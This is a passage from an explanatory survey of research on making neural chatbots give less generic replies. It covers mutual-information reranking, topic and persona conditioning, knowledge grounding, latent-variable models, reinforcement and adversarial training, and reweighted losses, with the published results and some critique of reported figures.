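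| System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence, beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, greedy | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| First version (language-model penalty) | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Second version (reranking) | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Translation | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 |
| Translation with neural reranking | 4.44 | 0.101 | 0.358 |

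Reranking more than doubled both measures of variety and gave the highest BLEU. Greedy decoding beat beam search on all three measures, so searching more thoroughly for the most probable reply made the results worse.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the BLEU gains. The test conversations were chosen partly for being relevant and interesting, so a system that gives dull replies does worse on them than it would on ordinary Twitter chat. The weights in the new scores, including the length bonus, were also tuned for BLEU, and some of the improvement may come from replies of a better length.

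For the model trained on subtitles, Li and colleagues tested on about 2,000 exchanges from film scripts, with one reference each.

| System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence, beam search | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| First version (language-model penalty) | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.066 |
| Second version (reranking) | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

Some of the percentage gains printed beside these scores are wrong. For example, the paper gives the rise from 1.28 to 1.44 as 28.2%, but it is 12.5%.

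Here the language-model penalty did better than reranking. Li and colleagues suggested that the subtitle model's candidates were so conservative that reranking them could make little difference. But Li's thesis gives different numbers for what appears to be the same test, with BLEU scores of 7.16 for beam search, 7.60 for the penalty and 8.26 for reranking. Both versions beat ordinary beam search on BLEU and variety in both sets of results, but it is unclear which is better for film dialogue.

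The published examples, a random sample, show both better replies and new mistakes. When someone on Twitter mentioned a song played at their parents' wedding, the ordinary system replied "I have no idea what you're talking about", and the reranked one asked "How old are they??" When another person asked how long it takes to learn a drill, the ordinary reply was "I don't even know", and the reranked one was "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which is more specific but doesn't answer the question. In the film test, the reply to "I'm losing my grip" changed from "I don't know what you are talking about" to "I'm the only one in the world". The candidates for "How old are you?" now included "Twenty-eight" and "Twenty-four", but also "Long".

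### What the judges preferred

Li and colleagues also had crowd workers compare reranked replies with those of four other systems on 1,000 Twitter messages. Five people judged each pair. The paper gives the average difference in score, where a positive number favours reranking:

| Compared with | Advantage of reranking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
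| Translation with neural reranking | 0.28 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, beam search | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, greedy | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |

The judges were told to prefer replies that were specific to the conversation over generic ones. The comparison is therefore good evidence that reranking made replies more specific, but it doesn't show that people would have preferred them without that instruction. In a separate test without it, seven judges rated each reranked reply for overall quality, and the average was 3.84 out of 5. No other system was rated, so this shows only that the replies were fairly acceptable.

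The translation systems gave the most varied replies, with a distinct-2 of about 0.35 compared with 0.27 for reranking, yet they lost by the widest margin. This confirms that distinct-n can't measure quality.

### A bland list stays bland

Reranking can only choose from the replies that beam search has found. Li and colleagues acknowledged this limit in the original paper, and two later papers measured it. In *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (2016), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky changed beam search to keep continuations of more of the partial replies. On subtitles, this raised BLEU from 1.30 to 1.42 without reranking, and from 1.88 to 2.21 with reranking. The extra variety therefore added more when the candidates were reranked (0.33) than when they were not (0.12). The benefit was greatest for long replies, where ordinary beam search produced nearly identical candidates.

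In *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky brought mutual information into the search itself. They trained models to estimate p(S|T) from an unfinished reply, so that the program could use the estimate at every word. Distinct-2 was 0.014 for beam search, 0.030 for reranking and 0.058 for the new method. For the message "what is up with those two?", beam search produced a reply saying it didn't know what was going on. The best that reranking could find was "i don't know what the hell's going on here!" The new method produced a suggestion to go back and have a look. But when they gave mutual information a large weight, the replies were more likely to be irrelevant.

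### Relevance or variety

In *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020), Huda Khayrallah and João Sedoc questioned whether the method is about variety. They argued that a score based on how well the reply predicts the message rewards relevance. A chatbot could answer every message about food with "What kind of food do you like?", which is relevant and reveals the subject but is still repetitive. Taken to an extreme, the second version of the score would favour a reply that repeats the message, since nothing predicts a message better.

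Their argument is right about replies to a single message. Google's similar correction left ten ways of accepting a meeting invitation, all specific to the email and all with the same meaning. When Li and colleagues added a penalty for overlapping words, they got different wordings, such as "I haven't a clue" instead of "I don't know", but not different meanings. Across many messages, however, relevance and variety are connected. If a chatbot gives every message the same reply, nothing about the message can be inferred from the reply, so the mutual information is zero. Making replies more relevant should therefore usually make a whole set of them more varied, as it did on Twitter.

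Reranking doesn't always help. For *SMRT Chatbots* (2020), Khayrallah and Sedoc trained a newer type of network on about 80,000 turns of practice conversation for learners of English, and reranked 100 candidate replies to each message. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 11.6% to 10.1%, and automatic quality scores fell slightly. They had tried several weights and kept the one with the best quality scores, which gave the message's probability only a tenth of the total weight, compared with about half on Twitter. Such a small weight could explain why reranking didn't help, but not why variety fell. Wu, Jiang and colleagues had also found little benefit in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (2018), where informative replies rose only from 27.0% to 28.2%.

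Reranking remained popular because it can improve a chatbot without retraining it. Li and several of the same colleagues used it in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016), and Microsoft used it in 2019 for DialoGPT, a much larger chatbot. Methods for newer language models have also reused the subtraction from the first version. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) subtracts a weaker model's log-probability from a stronger one's, and keeps the text grammatical by allowing only words that are reasonably probable under the stronger model. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the score that each word gets when the model has no context, and adds a penalty for repetition. In tests on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, this shifted choices from the two most probable words towards those ranked third to twelfth, which people choose more often than the model normally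 does.

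## Giving the model something to say: topics, personas, facts and latent variables, 2016 to 2018

Reranking starts from replies that a model has already written, but from 2016 several groups tried to give the model more to work with before it wrote. Mou, Song and colleagues (2016) agreed in *Sequence to Backward and Forward Sequences* that picking the most probable reply favours generic ones, but suggested that replies may also be generic because the message contains too little information about what to reply.

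The answer to "What did you do at the weekend?" depends on who is replying, what has happened to them and what they feel like discussing, so nobody could work it out from the question alone. Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, argued that a conversation usually allows many valid replies, each fitting different unstated facts, such as the hobbies of the person replying. A model that receives only the conversation has to spread its probability over all those replies.

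In the earlier example, a generic reply needs just over 2% of the probability to beat 47 equally likely specific ones. If extra input ruled out all but two of the specific replies, the generic one would need more than a third. Better input could therefore stop a chatbot from giving generic replies, even if it always picks the most probable reply.

### Keywords and topic words

The first words of a reply largely determine the rest, so Mou and colleagues' program chooses a noun first and writes the reply around it. It scores each of about 2,500 candidate nouns by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each word of the message, adds up the scores, and picks the noun with the highest total. Li and colleagues had applied PMI to a whole message and a whole reply.

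One network then writes backwards from the noun to the first word of the reply. Another network puts these words in the normal order and writes the rest. The noun can therefore appear anywhere in the reply.

The data came from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum. Mou and colleagues trained the networks on 500,000 message-reply pairs and calculated the PMI scores from 100 million. They decided against BLEU after two volunteers wrote their own replies to more than 50 messages and one volunteer's replies shared no two-word sequence with the references. Instead, three volunteers rated replies to 100 messages from 0 (bad) to 2 (good). In this table, higher entropy means that the characters in the replies are rarer on average.

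| System | Average rating | Entropy per character |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 0.58 | 6.96 |
| Backward and forward, no keyword | 0.46 | 6.97 |
| Backward and forward, with keyword | 0.67 | 9.14 |
| Real replies | not rated | 8.83 |

Three other volunteers compared replies to another 100 messages. They preferred the keyword system in 49.3% of cases and the ordinary model in 24.7%. When someone wrote that they had passed the second round of a university's exam, the ordinary model replied "Me too!" and the keyword system asked for their score.

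Li and colleagues had told their judges to prefer specific replies, but Mou and colleagues deliberately did not define a good reply. The result from Mou and colleagues is therefore better evidence that people like specific replies, although it comes from only six people. Even the best average rating was below 1, the score for a borderline reply.

Mou and colleagues also considered why the ordinary model gave such dull replies. Either it had learned nothing more specific than "me too", or it had learned more specific replies but seldom produced them after starting with a common word. They favoured the second explanation, because adding a keyword made the rest of the reply less commonplace too. Excluding the keyword, entropy was 7.42, compared with 6.97 when the same networks had no keyword. This shows that the networks could write about a specific subject when given one, but not that they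 could have selected a suitable subject, because the PMI scores used to choose the keyword came from 200 times as much data as the networks were trained on.

Xing, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Topic Aware Neural Response Generation*, gave the decoder many words to choose from instead of one. They trained a topic model, a statistical model that groups words that tend to occur together, on 30 million Weibo posts to find 200 topics. For each message, the program picks a topic and takes its 100 most probable words, leaving out very common ones. For "My skin is so dry", the topic words include "hydrate" and "moisturize".

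The topic words affect the reply in two ways. Before each word, the decoder forms a weighted mixture of the topic words, much as attention does with the words of the message. The weights depend on the message and on the reply so far. Topic words also get some extra probability:

p(word) = p_V(word) + p_K(word)

Here p_V covers the whole vocabulary, and p_K is zero for any word that is not a topic word.

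Xing and colleagues trained their model on 5 million message-reply pairs from the forum Baidu Tieba. Three people who knew the forum well labelled each of the replies to 1,000 messages as informative, suitable but generic, or unsuitable.

| System | Informative | Generic | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence with attention | 32.3% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| The same, with mutual-information reranking | 33.1% | 34.8% | 32.1% |
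| Topic attention only | 42.3% | 27.6% | 30.0% |
| Topic attention and extra probability | 44.7% | 24.9% | 30.4% |

Adding topic words reduced the share of generic replies by about a third without producing more unsuitable ones, while reranking had little effect. Most of the improvement came from the attention over the topic words. When Xing and colleagues replaced it with a fixed summary of those words, the share of informative replies fell to 35.9%. For the message about dry skin, the reranked reply was "Me too", while the topic system advised the writer to hydrate and moisturize.

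Keyword and topic methods give the reply a subject early on, and they add knowledge from a larger collection of text about what usually goes with a given message. But because they compute the keyword or topic from the message, information about the speaker or the world has to come from another source.

### Speakers and facts

In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li and colleagues gave the decoder information about who was replying. Each speaker has a vector, a list of numbers that goes into the decoder at every word along with the previous word's embedding. Training adjusts these vectors together with the rest of the model, so nobody has to record a speaker's age or home town. Speakers who write alike end up with similar vectors. The model can therefore give a plausible answer about where a British-sounding speaker lives, even if that speaker's home never appears in the training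 data, because of what similar speakers wrote.

The training data were 24.7 million Twitter triples with replies from 74,003 frequent users. Speaker vectors lowered perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2. BLEU rose from 0.92 to 1.12 with ordinary beam search, and from 1.41 to 1.66 with mutual-information reranking. The paper reports these gains as 21.7% and 11.7%, and interprets the smaller second gain as a sign that speaker vectors had already made the replies less bland, leaving less for reranking to improve. But the scores give a second gain of 17.7%, which is larger than the first in absolute terms, so they are little evidence for this interpretation.

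The human test measured consistency, not blandness. An ordinary model with reranking had replied that it lived in Los Angeles, in Madrid and in England, depending on how the question was worded. Judges compared the consistency of this model and the speaker model on 24 pairs of related questions, using 20 random speakers for each pair. Leaving out ties, they found the speaker model at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7% of cases. The speaker model was clearly more consistent in 6.1% of comparisons, and the ordinary model in 1.6%. Li and colleagues called their gains "not spectacular".

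The published examples are somewhat more specific. When asked what company it worked for, the ordinary model replied "I work for a company." With the vectors of ten random users, its answers included a gas station, a cafe and retail, but one still had the user working "for a company" and another was "I don't know".

Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2018), in *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, pointed out that most of the world's knowledge does not appear in any collection of conversations. If someone says they are going to a restaurant, an ordinary model can wish them a great time, but a person who has eaten there can recommend a dish. The researchers therefore added 1.1 million customer tips from Foursquare, a site for reviewing local businesses.

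The program looks for the Twitter name of a business in the message, finds the tips about that business, and keeps the ten whose words best match the message. Write u for the encoder's summary of the conversation. Each tip i has two vectors, mᵢ for matching and cᵢ for content. The network calculates a weight pᵢ for each tip from how well mᵢ matches u, with the weights adding up to 1. The decoder then starts from

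u + Σ pᵢcᵢ

instead of from u alone. New tips can go into the collection without any retraining.

The baseline was a sequence-to-sequence model trained on 23 million general Twitter conversations. The new system used the tips and was also trained on about a million conversations that mentioned businesses. A control system was trained on the extra conversations but had no tips. All of them used mutual-information reranking. Seven judges compared each pair of replies, and an informativeness score of 0.5 means they had no preference between a system and the baseline.

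| System | Perplexity on business conversations | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 214.4 | 0.55 | 4.14% | – |
| Extra conversations, no tips | 82.5 | 0.80 | 2.35% | 0.499 |
| Extra conversations and tips | 77.6 | 1.08 | 7.08% | 0.521 |

The extra conversations accounted for almost all of the fall in perplexity, but on their own they made the replies less varied and, according to judges, no more informative. The gain in informativeness, which was statistically significant but small, therefore probably came from the tips. Judges found the replies about as appropriate as the baseline's (0.505).

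Ghazvininejad and colleagues trained a version of the model to reproduce the tips themselves. Its replies were similarly informative (0.522) but clearly less appropriate (0.463). Another version, trained on both tasks, answered someone who wanted more vegetarian options at a burger restaurant with "This is the best j.crew in the world. Try the lemonade!"

### A variable for what nobody recorded

A dataset may contain the name of a speaker or a restaurant, but it rarely records the mood or intention behind a reply. A latent variable is an unobserved random quantity inside a model, meant here to represent the choice of what to say. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) compares it with a speaker vector and suggests that it may let a model learn a more useful representation than one based strictly on speaker or topic.

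Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016), in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, added a latent variable to HRED, their earlier hierarchical model, to make VHRED. They argued that HRED and similar models generated poor replies because they made random choices only when picking the next word. Each word has to fit the words just before it but is only weakly connected to those much later, so training favours short-range fluency over the general direction of a reply. VHRED first draws a list of random numbers, z, for the whole reply, and the decoder then uses z at every word. Ideally, z determines properties such as the topic or sentiment before the decoder picks the first word.

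Zhao and colleagues used a similar design, the conditional variational autoencoder. *A Hierarchical Latent Structure for Variational Conversation Modeling* (2018) notes that VHRED has the same basic structure.

Training such a model by maximum likelihood is difficult. Write c for the conversation so far and r for the real reply. The probability p(r|c) is now an average over every possible value of z, which is infeasible to compute. Training therefore maximises a quantity that can never exceed log p(r|c), the evidence lower bound:

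log p(r|c) ≥ E[log p(r|z, c)] − KL(q(z|r, c) ‖ p(z|c))

The bound involves two normal distributions over z, and a separate network calculates the mean and variance of each. The prior, p(z|c), depends only on the conversation c, and the program draws z from it when talking to a user. The recognition distribution, q(z|r, c), also depends on the real reply r, and the program draws z from it during training.

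- **E[log p(r|z, c)]** is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the real reply when z comes from the recognition distribution. This reconstruction term rises when z contains useful information about the reply.
- **KL(q ‖ p)**, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log q(z|r, c) − log p(z|c), with z again drawn from the recognition distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and grows as z carries more information that the conversation did not supply. Without this term, the recognition network could pack the whole reply into z, and the decoder would fail with real users, when there is no reply to copy.

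### Why the decoder ignores the latent variable

The KL term often falls to zero during training. The recognition distribution then matches the prior, z carries no information about the reply, and the decoder doesn't use it. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, saw this in most of their training runs on single sentences.

The earlier example, in which one of the specific replies had a probability of 2%, helps to explain why. A decoder that ignores z gives that reply a log-probability of log 0.02, or −3.9, and the KL term is zero. If z instead completely determines the reply, the reconstruction term is log 1, or 0, but the KL term is 3.9, because z has to single out a reply that had a probability of only 2% under the prior. The bound is −3.9 either way, so using z doesn't improve it when the decoder can represent all the probabilities by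 itself.

According to Bowman and colleagues, random variation in z disrupts the decoder early in training, and predicting each word from the previous ones is easier. Once the decoder ignores z, the recognition network gets almost no signal about how to make z useful, so the decoder keeps ignoring it. Early image models had less trouble because their decoders predicted each pixel independently and needed z to coordinate the pixels.

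Bowman and colleagues proposed two remedies. KL annealing multiplies the KL term by a weight that starts at zero and gradually rises to one, so the decoder can learn to use z before the full penalty applies. Word dropout hides some of the previous words from the decoder during training, so it has to rely more on z. VHRED used both, hiding 25% of the words and raising the weight to one over the first 60,000 batches of Twitter data.

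Zhao and colleagues added a bag-of-words loss. An extra network has to predict all the words of the reply at once, in no particular order, from z and the conversation. It doesn't receive the previous words, so it can only do well if z contains information about the whole reply. Training adds the log-probability of these words to the bound. Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text:

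| Training method | Reconstruction perplexity | KL term |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 122.0 | 0.05 |
| KL annealing | 111.5 | 2.02 |
| Bag-of-words loss | 97.7 | 7.41 |
| Both | 73.0 | 15.94 |

With annealing alone, the KL term fell again once its weight reached one, so Zhao and colleagues had to stop training early. The bag-of-words loss kept the KL term from falling.

The low perplexities measure how well the model reconstructs a sentence when z already contains information about that sentence, and they leave out the KL penalty, so they don't mean that the model predicts new sentences better. When Bowman and colleagues included the penalty, their model did slightly worse than an ordinary one, with a loss per sentence of 101 compared with 100. These remedies do make z affect the output. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) reports that, without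 annealing, different values of z produced nearly the same sentence.

### Results for VHRED

Serban and colleagues trained VHRED on about 750,000 Twitter conversations. To compare it with HRED and an ordinary LSTM model, they asked crowd workers which of two replies was more appropriate. Short conversations had at least 20 words and punctuation marks, and long ones at least 80.

| Comparison | VHRED preferred | Other preferred | Neither |
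|---|---|---|---|
| HRED, short conversations | 42.0% | 31.9% | 26.2% |
| HRED, long conversations | 41.5% | 29.4% | 29.1% |
| LSTM, short conversations | 32.3% | 42.5% | 25.2% |
| LSTM, long conversations | 41.9% | 36.8% | 21.3% |

Serban and colleagues said the LSTM beat VHRED because its generic replies were safe in many contexts and so more likely to seem appropriate. This is plausible, but HRED lost to VHRED in short conversations even though its replies were about as commonplace as the LSTM's by their own measure (an entropy of 6.73 bits per word, compared with 6.75 for the LSTM).

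On Twitter, VHRED's replies contained slightly more information than those of the other models, averaging 85 bits in total, compared with 78 for HRED, 76 for the LSTM and 167 for human replies. In technical conversations about Ubuntu, VHRED's replies were shorter than HRED's and contained less information, 71 bits compared with 83.

### Is it only noise?

Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, argued that latent-variable models bypass the problem, because their variety comes from the random choice of z and the underlying sequence-to-sequence model is no better than before. They suspected that the underlying model was overconfident, giving too much probability to a few words, and proposed penalising this during training.

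The two earlier papers already contain an answer, which is that it matters where the randomness enters. Serban and colleagues' argument about the direction of a reply applies to randomness in z but not to randomness in the choice of each word. Zhao and colleagues tested the difference. Their baseline had no latent variable and sampled each word. Their models sampled z and then used greedy decoding, so all the variety came from z. They trained these models on 2,316 telephone conversations from the Switchboard corpus. One version also learned to predict the dialogue act of the reply, meaning its function, such as a statement, a yes or a request to repeat.

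Researchers generated several replies to each context and compared them with several reference replies. Precision measures how well each generated reply matches the closest reference, and recall measures how well each reference matches the closest generated reply.

| System | Dialogue-act precision | Dialogue-act recall | BLEU-4 precision | BLEU-4 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, sampling words | 0.736 | 0.514 | 0.226 | 0.215 |
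| Latent variable | 0.704 | 0.604 | 0.223 | 0.248 |
| Latent variable and dialogue acts | 0.721 | 0.598 | 0.262 | 0.272 |

Recall improved on both measures, so sampling the latent variable z covered more of the possible replies than sampling words did. This is evidence that the kind of noise matters. But a classifier with 71% accuracy chose many of the reference replies, and nobody rated the model's replies. In one published example, a caller asks whether people do a lot of recycling in Georgia. The model with dialogue acts produces a request to repeat, two statements and a yes. These replies differ, but one of the statements, "okay I am sure about a recycling center", makes little sense.

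VHRED's human evaluation can't settle the question, because VHRED sampled z while the baselines used only beam search. Serban and colleagues didn't sample from the baselines, partly because they considered it well known that sampling gave poor results. But in their HRED paper, sampled replies had often stayed on topic.

Jiang and de Rijke are right that a latent variable doesn't make the model's single most probable reply any less generic. How serious this is depends on why the replies are generic. If the message allows many different replies, a random draw is a reasonable way to choose among them.

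Newer work on language models gives some support to making the choice early. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025), models given a random string at the start of the input and then decoded greedily did better on simple tests of creativity than models that sampled each word. One suggested reason is that a model can then work out a single idea instead of handling several at every step. The paper leaves open why the method works and whether it helps outside these tests.

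### After 2020

Some larger chatbots continued to use latent variables for a while. *PLATO* (2019) gave a model a latent variable with a fixed set of possible values, and trained it on large collections of conversations both to write replies and to recognise which value fits a given reply. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) reported that many recent systems were still built on HRED. Most of today's assistants have no such variable and sample words instead.

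Speaker vectors did less well. *Dialogue History Matters!* (2021) tried them in a system that selects existing replies, but left them out because they brought little benefit for the extra computation. Meanwhile, researchers had begun to create datasets of conversations written around personas or facts. Modern assistants can take a persona description or a page from a web search as ordinary text in their input, without a special vector or memory network.

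## Changing what training rewards, 2016 to 2020

The models with topics, personas or latent variables still learned mainly by maximising the likelihood of real replies, or a lower bound on it. From 2016, several groups changed this objective. Some rewarded whole replies or conversations, while others kept the likelihood but gave less weight to frequent words and replies.

### Two chatbots in conversation

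Likelihood training scores a reply without regard to what follows it, so it doesn't penalize "I don't know" for tending to end a conversation. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to correct this with reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with the highest rewards. In their system, each action was a whole reply, and the program learned from simulated conversations between two chatbots.

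Each reply earned three rewards. Write a for the new reply, q for the turn it answers, and c for the last two turns together. The first reward is for being easy to answer:

r₁ = −(1/8) × Σ (1/Nₛ) log p(s | a)

The sum runs over a hand-made list of eight dull replies, including "I don't know what you are talking about" and "I have no idea", and Nₛ is the number of words in dull reply s. An ordinary sequence-to-sequence model gives the probability that s would follow a. If the words of the dull replies have a typical probability of 0.5 each, r₁ is about 0.7; at 0.1, it is 2.3. The formula penalises a chatbot for drawing a dull reply rather than for giving one, but dull replies often draw more of the same. In one simulated conversation, two older chatbots got stuck in a loop, with one saying it did not understand and the other accusing it of talking nonsense.

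The second reward is for adding new information:

r₂ = −log cos(h, h′)

Here h and h′ are the encoder's summaries of two consecutive turns by the same speaker. The cosine is 1 when h and h′ point in the same direction, so exact repetition gets a reward of zero.

The third reward is for coherence:

r₃ = (1/Nₐ) log p(a | c) + (1/N_q) log p(q | a)

This is close to the mutual-information score that Li and several of the same colleagues had used for reranking, except that each term is divided by a length in words. The total reward was 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃.

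Li and colleagues first trained a model by maximum likelihood on about 80 million subtitle examples, then trained it further with mutual information as the only reward. The simulated conversations came next, at two turns each and later up to five. Using a method called policy gradient, the program raised the log-probability of its replies in proportion to the conversation's reward.

| System | Average turns | Distinct-2 |
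|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 2.68 | 0.015 |
| Mutual-information reranking | 3.40 | 0.031 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.48 | 0.041 |

A conversation counted as over when a chatbot used one of eight dull phrases or largely repeated itself. Since training had rewarded almost the same things, the longer conversations are weak evidence of better ones. Human judgements are more useful here. Judges compared the new system with mutual-information reranking:

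| Question | New system better | Reranking better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which five-turn conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The rewards improved conversations much more than individual replies. This may be partly because the new chatbot tended to end its replies with a question. When asked its age, it replied "I'm 16, why are you asking?", while the old one gave only its age. The new chatbot also changed the subject at times, and two chatbots could keep asking each other's name and age, because r₂ compares only consecutive turns by one speaker. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that rewards should ideally come from people.

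### A classifier as the judge

A year later, *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-written rewards with a learned one. Its method, adversarial training, came from image generation and trains two networks together. A classifier learns to tell human replies from the chatbot's, and the chatbot's reward for a reply is the probability the classifier assigns to that reply being human. If the chatbot says "I don't know" far more often than people do, the classifier can learn to recognise this, and the reward for saying it falls.

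The method works less smoothly for text than for images. An image program can adjust each pixel slightly in the direction the classifier's gradient indicates, but a chatbot can't adjust a word slightly, so it has to try whole replies and see how they score. Suppose it answers "What's your name?" with "I don't know", and the human reply is "I am John". A single low score discourages all three words equally, although "I" was a good start. Li and colleagues gave each word its own reward by completing the unfinished reply five times at random and averaging the classifier's scores. A twenty-word reply needed a hundred completions, so they had to spread the work over eight graphics processors.

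Training still broke down after a few hours, with perplexity rising sharply. If the chatbot temporarily gets worse, the classifier identifies nearly all of its replies as machine-generated, so the rewards are uniformly low. These rewards show that the replies are bad but not what a good one would look like, and the chatbot has almost no chance of finding one by random sampling. The remedy was to alternate the adversarial updates with ordinary likelihood training on real replies. *End-to-end Adversarial Learning for Generative Conversational Agents* (2017) describes a chatbot that needed the same mixture.

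Judges preferred the adversarial system to mutual-information reranking for 62% of single replies and preferred reranking for 18%. For three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. The gain on single replies was much larger than the gain from hand-written rewards.

Li and colleagues also trained two separate classifiers as a test, one to distinguish a system's replies from human ones and the other to distinguish the system's replies from human replies picked at random.

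| System | Mistaken for human | Distinguished from random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training, beam search | 3.7% | 94.2% |
| Mutual-information reranking | 7.3% | 95.3% |
| Adversarial training, reward per word | 9.8% | 95.2% |
| Likelihood training, sampling | 37.2% | 67.9% |

A score of 50% in the first column would mean the classifier could only guess. Sampling from the ordinary likelihood-trained model came much closer to this than adversarial training did, without any change to the objective. But the sampled replies were also hard to tell from randomly chosen human replies, and some were incoherent or irrelevant. The model had apparently learned how varied human replies are, but was much worse at making its own replies fit the message.

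### Adding information to the adversarial objective

Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, argued that making replies informative and making them diverse are separate problems, much as Khayrallah and Sedoc later separated relevance from variety. Zhang and colleagues expected adversarial training to help with diversity, and added a term for informativeness:

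adversarial objective + λ × E[log q(message | reply)]

The network q predicts the message from the chatbot's reply. Apart from a constant, the new term is a lower bound on the mutual information between messages and replies, so raising it during training should make replies more specific. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.1. Because q can also end up predicting the same message for many replies, a second version trained both the chatbot and q adversarially.

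They also made word choice smooth, so that the classifier's gradient could reach the chatbot directly. The chatbot drew its random numbers once, before the first word, and then passed on a weighted mixture of words that closely approximated the most probable one. Training still began with maximum likelihood and kept a small amount of it throughout.

On Reddit, distinct-2 was 0.153 for the ordinary model, 0.199 with adversarial training alone and 0.220 for the two-way version, compared with 0.616 for people. When someone asked "Why would he throw a lighter at you?", the ordinary model replied "I don't know", and a one-way version with the information term replied "Though he didn't use a potato." Seven judges compared replies to 600 messages and found the two-way version more informative than mutual-information reranking, by 51.6% to 48.4%, and about equally relevant. Adversarial training without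 the information term did no better than reranking (49.5% to 50.5%). These differences are very small for a method that took 3.5 times as much computation as the ordinary model.

He and Glass (2019) had less success with adversarial training. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, they tried a basic version on three datasets and measured how often a chatbot gave its most common reply. The rate rose from 37% to 49% on telephone conversations and fell only from 20% to 18.8% on film subtitles. The large gain that Li and colleagues reported therefore probably depended on refinements such as the reward for each word.

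### Giving generic examples less weight

A simpler approach keeps the real replies as the target and changes how much each one counts in training. Li and colleagues had already done this as a side measure in their adversarial system, giving replies with rarer words a higher learning rate.

Liu, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Less Generic Responses in Neural Conversation Models*, made it the main method. They multiplied each reply's loss by a weight that depends on its frequency and length. Write f for the number of times that the reply occurs in the data beyond the first three, and d for the difference between its length and the average length. The program calculates

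(e^(−0.33f) + e^(−0.33d)) / 2

and divides the result by the highest value among the replies to the same message. For a post about how good it is to be single, "Would you like to have a date with me?", which occurred 173 times in the data, got a weight of 0.04. A reply from someone who had been single for 23 years, and found it lonely, got a weight of 1.

Liu and colleagues trained on 7 million Chinese pairs. Three people rated replies to 500 messages, and a reply was acceptable if it was readable and relevant, even if generic.

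| Method | Fluency (0 to 2) | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.96 | 42% |
| Weight for frequency only | 1.95 | 42% |
| Weight for length only | 1.97 | 51% |
| Both weights | 1.96 | 55% |
| Mutual-information reranking | 1.94 | 41% |

Replies became more acceptable with no loss of fluency. Across 100,000 further messages, the model replied "I don't know, either" 847 times, down from 3,296. But the frequency weight did nothing by itself. It rarely applied, because only about 0.5% of the replies in the data occurred more than three times in exactly the same form. Most of the gain came from giving less weight to very short and very long replies.

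Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, weighted individual words instead. They found that 72% of their model's test replies began with "I", compared with 14% of the training replies, and attributed this to frequent words contributing more to the total loss. That explanation is questionable, because frequent words have to count more often in the loss for a model to learn how frequent they are. The researchers also used greedy decoding, which would choose "I" too often even if the model's probabilities were right.

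Their loss for a real next word y is

−w(y) × log p(y | message, earlier words)

The usual loss weights every word equally. In the preferred version of the weighted loss, the weight w(y) of a word y is 1 minus the ratio of y's frequency to that of the most common word, and the weights are then scaled to average 1. The frequencies come from the replies of an already trained model, so the words that this model overuses get less weight.

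On subtitles, distinct-2 rose from 8.6% to 20.5%. However, the same model reached 14.2% when Jiang and colleagues trained it for longer in smaller batches with the usual loss, so almost half of the gain didn't come from the weights. On Twitter, extra training didn't help, and the weights raised distinct-2 from 17.7% to 24.2%. Crowd workers who judged the Twitter replies on relevance, interest and grammar preferred the new model's to the ordinary model's by 39% to 22%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that training was less stable than with the usual loss, and starting from scratch with the new loss brought no consistent improvement.

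### Teaching a model what not to say

He and Glass's negative training directly discourages generic replies, whereas weights only reduce the influence of generic examples. During training, their program has the chatbot reply to each message and counts its recent replies. If one reply makes up more than a set share of them, the program lowers that reply's log-probability for the message and raises the real reply's. They developed the method for malicious replies as well as frequent ones. Wu and colleagues also aimed to make universal replies less probable, by adding a ranking loss. Their work belongs with the later experiments on what causes generic replies.

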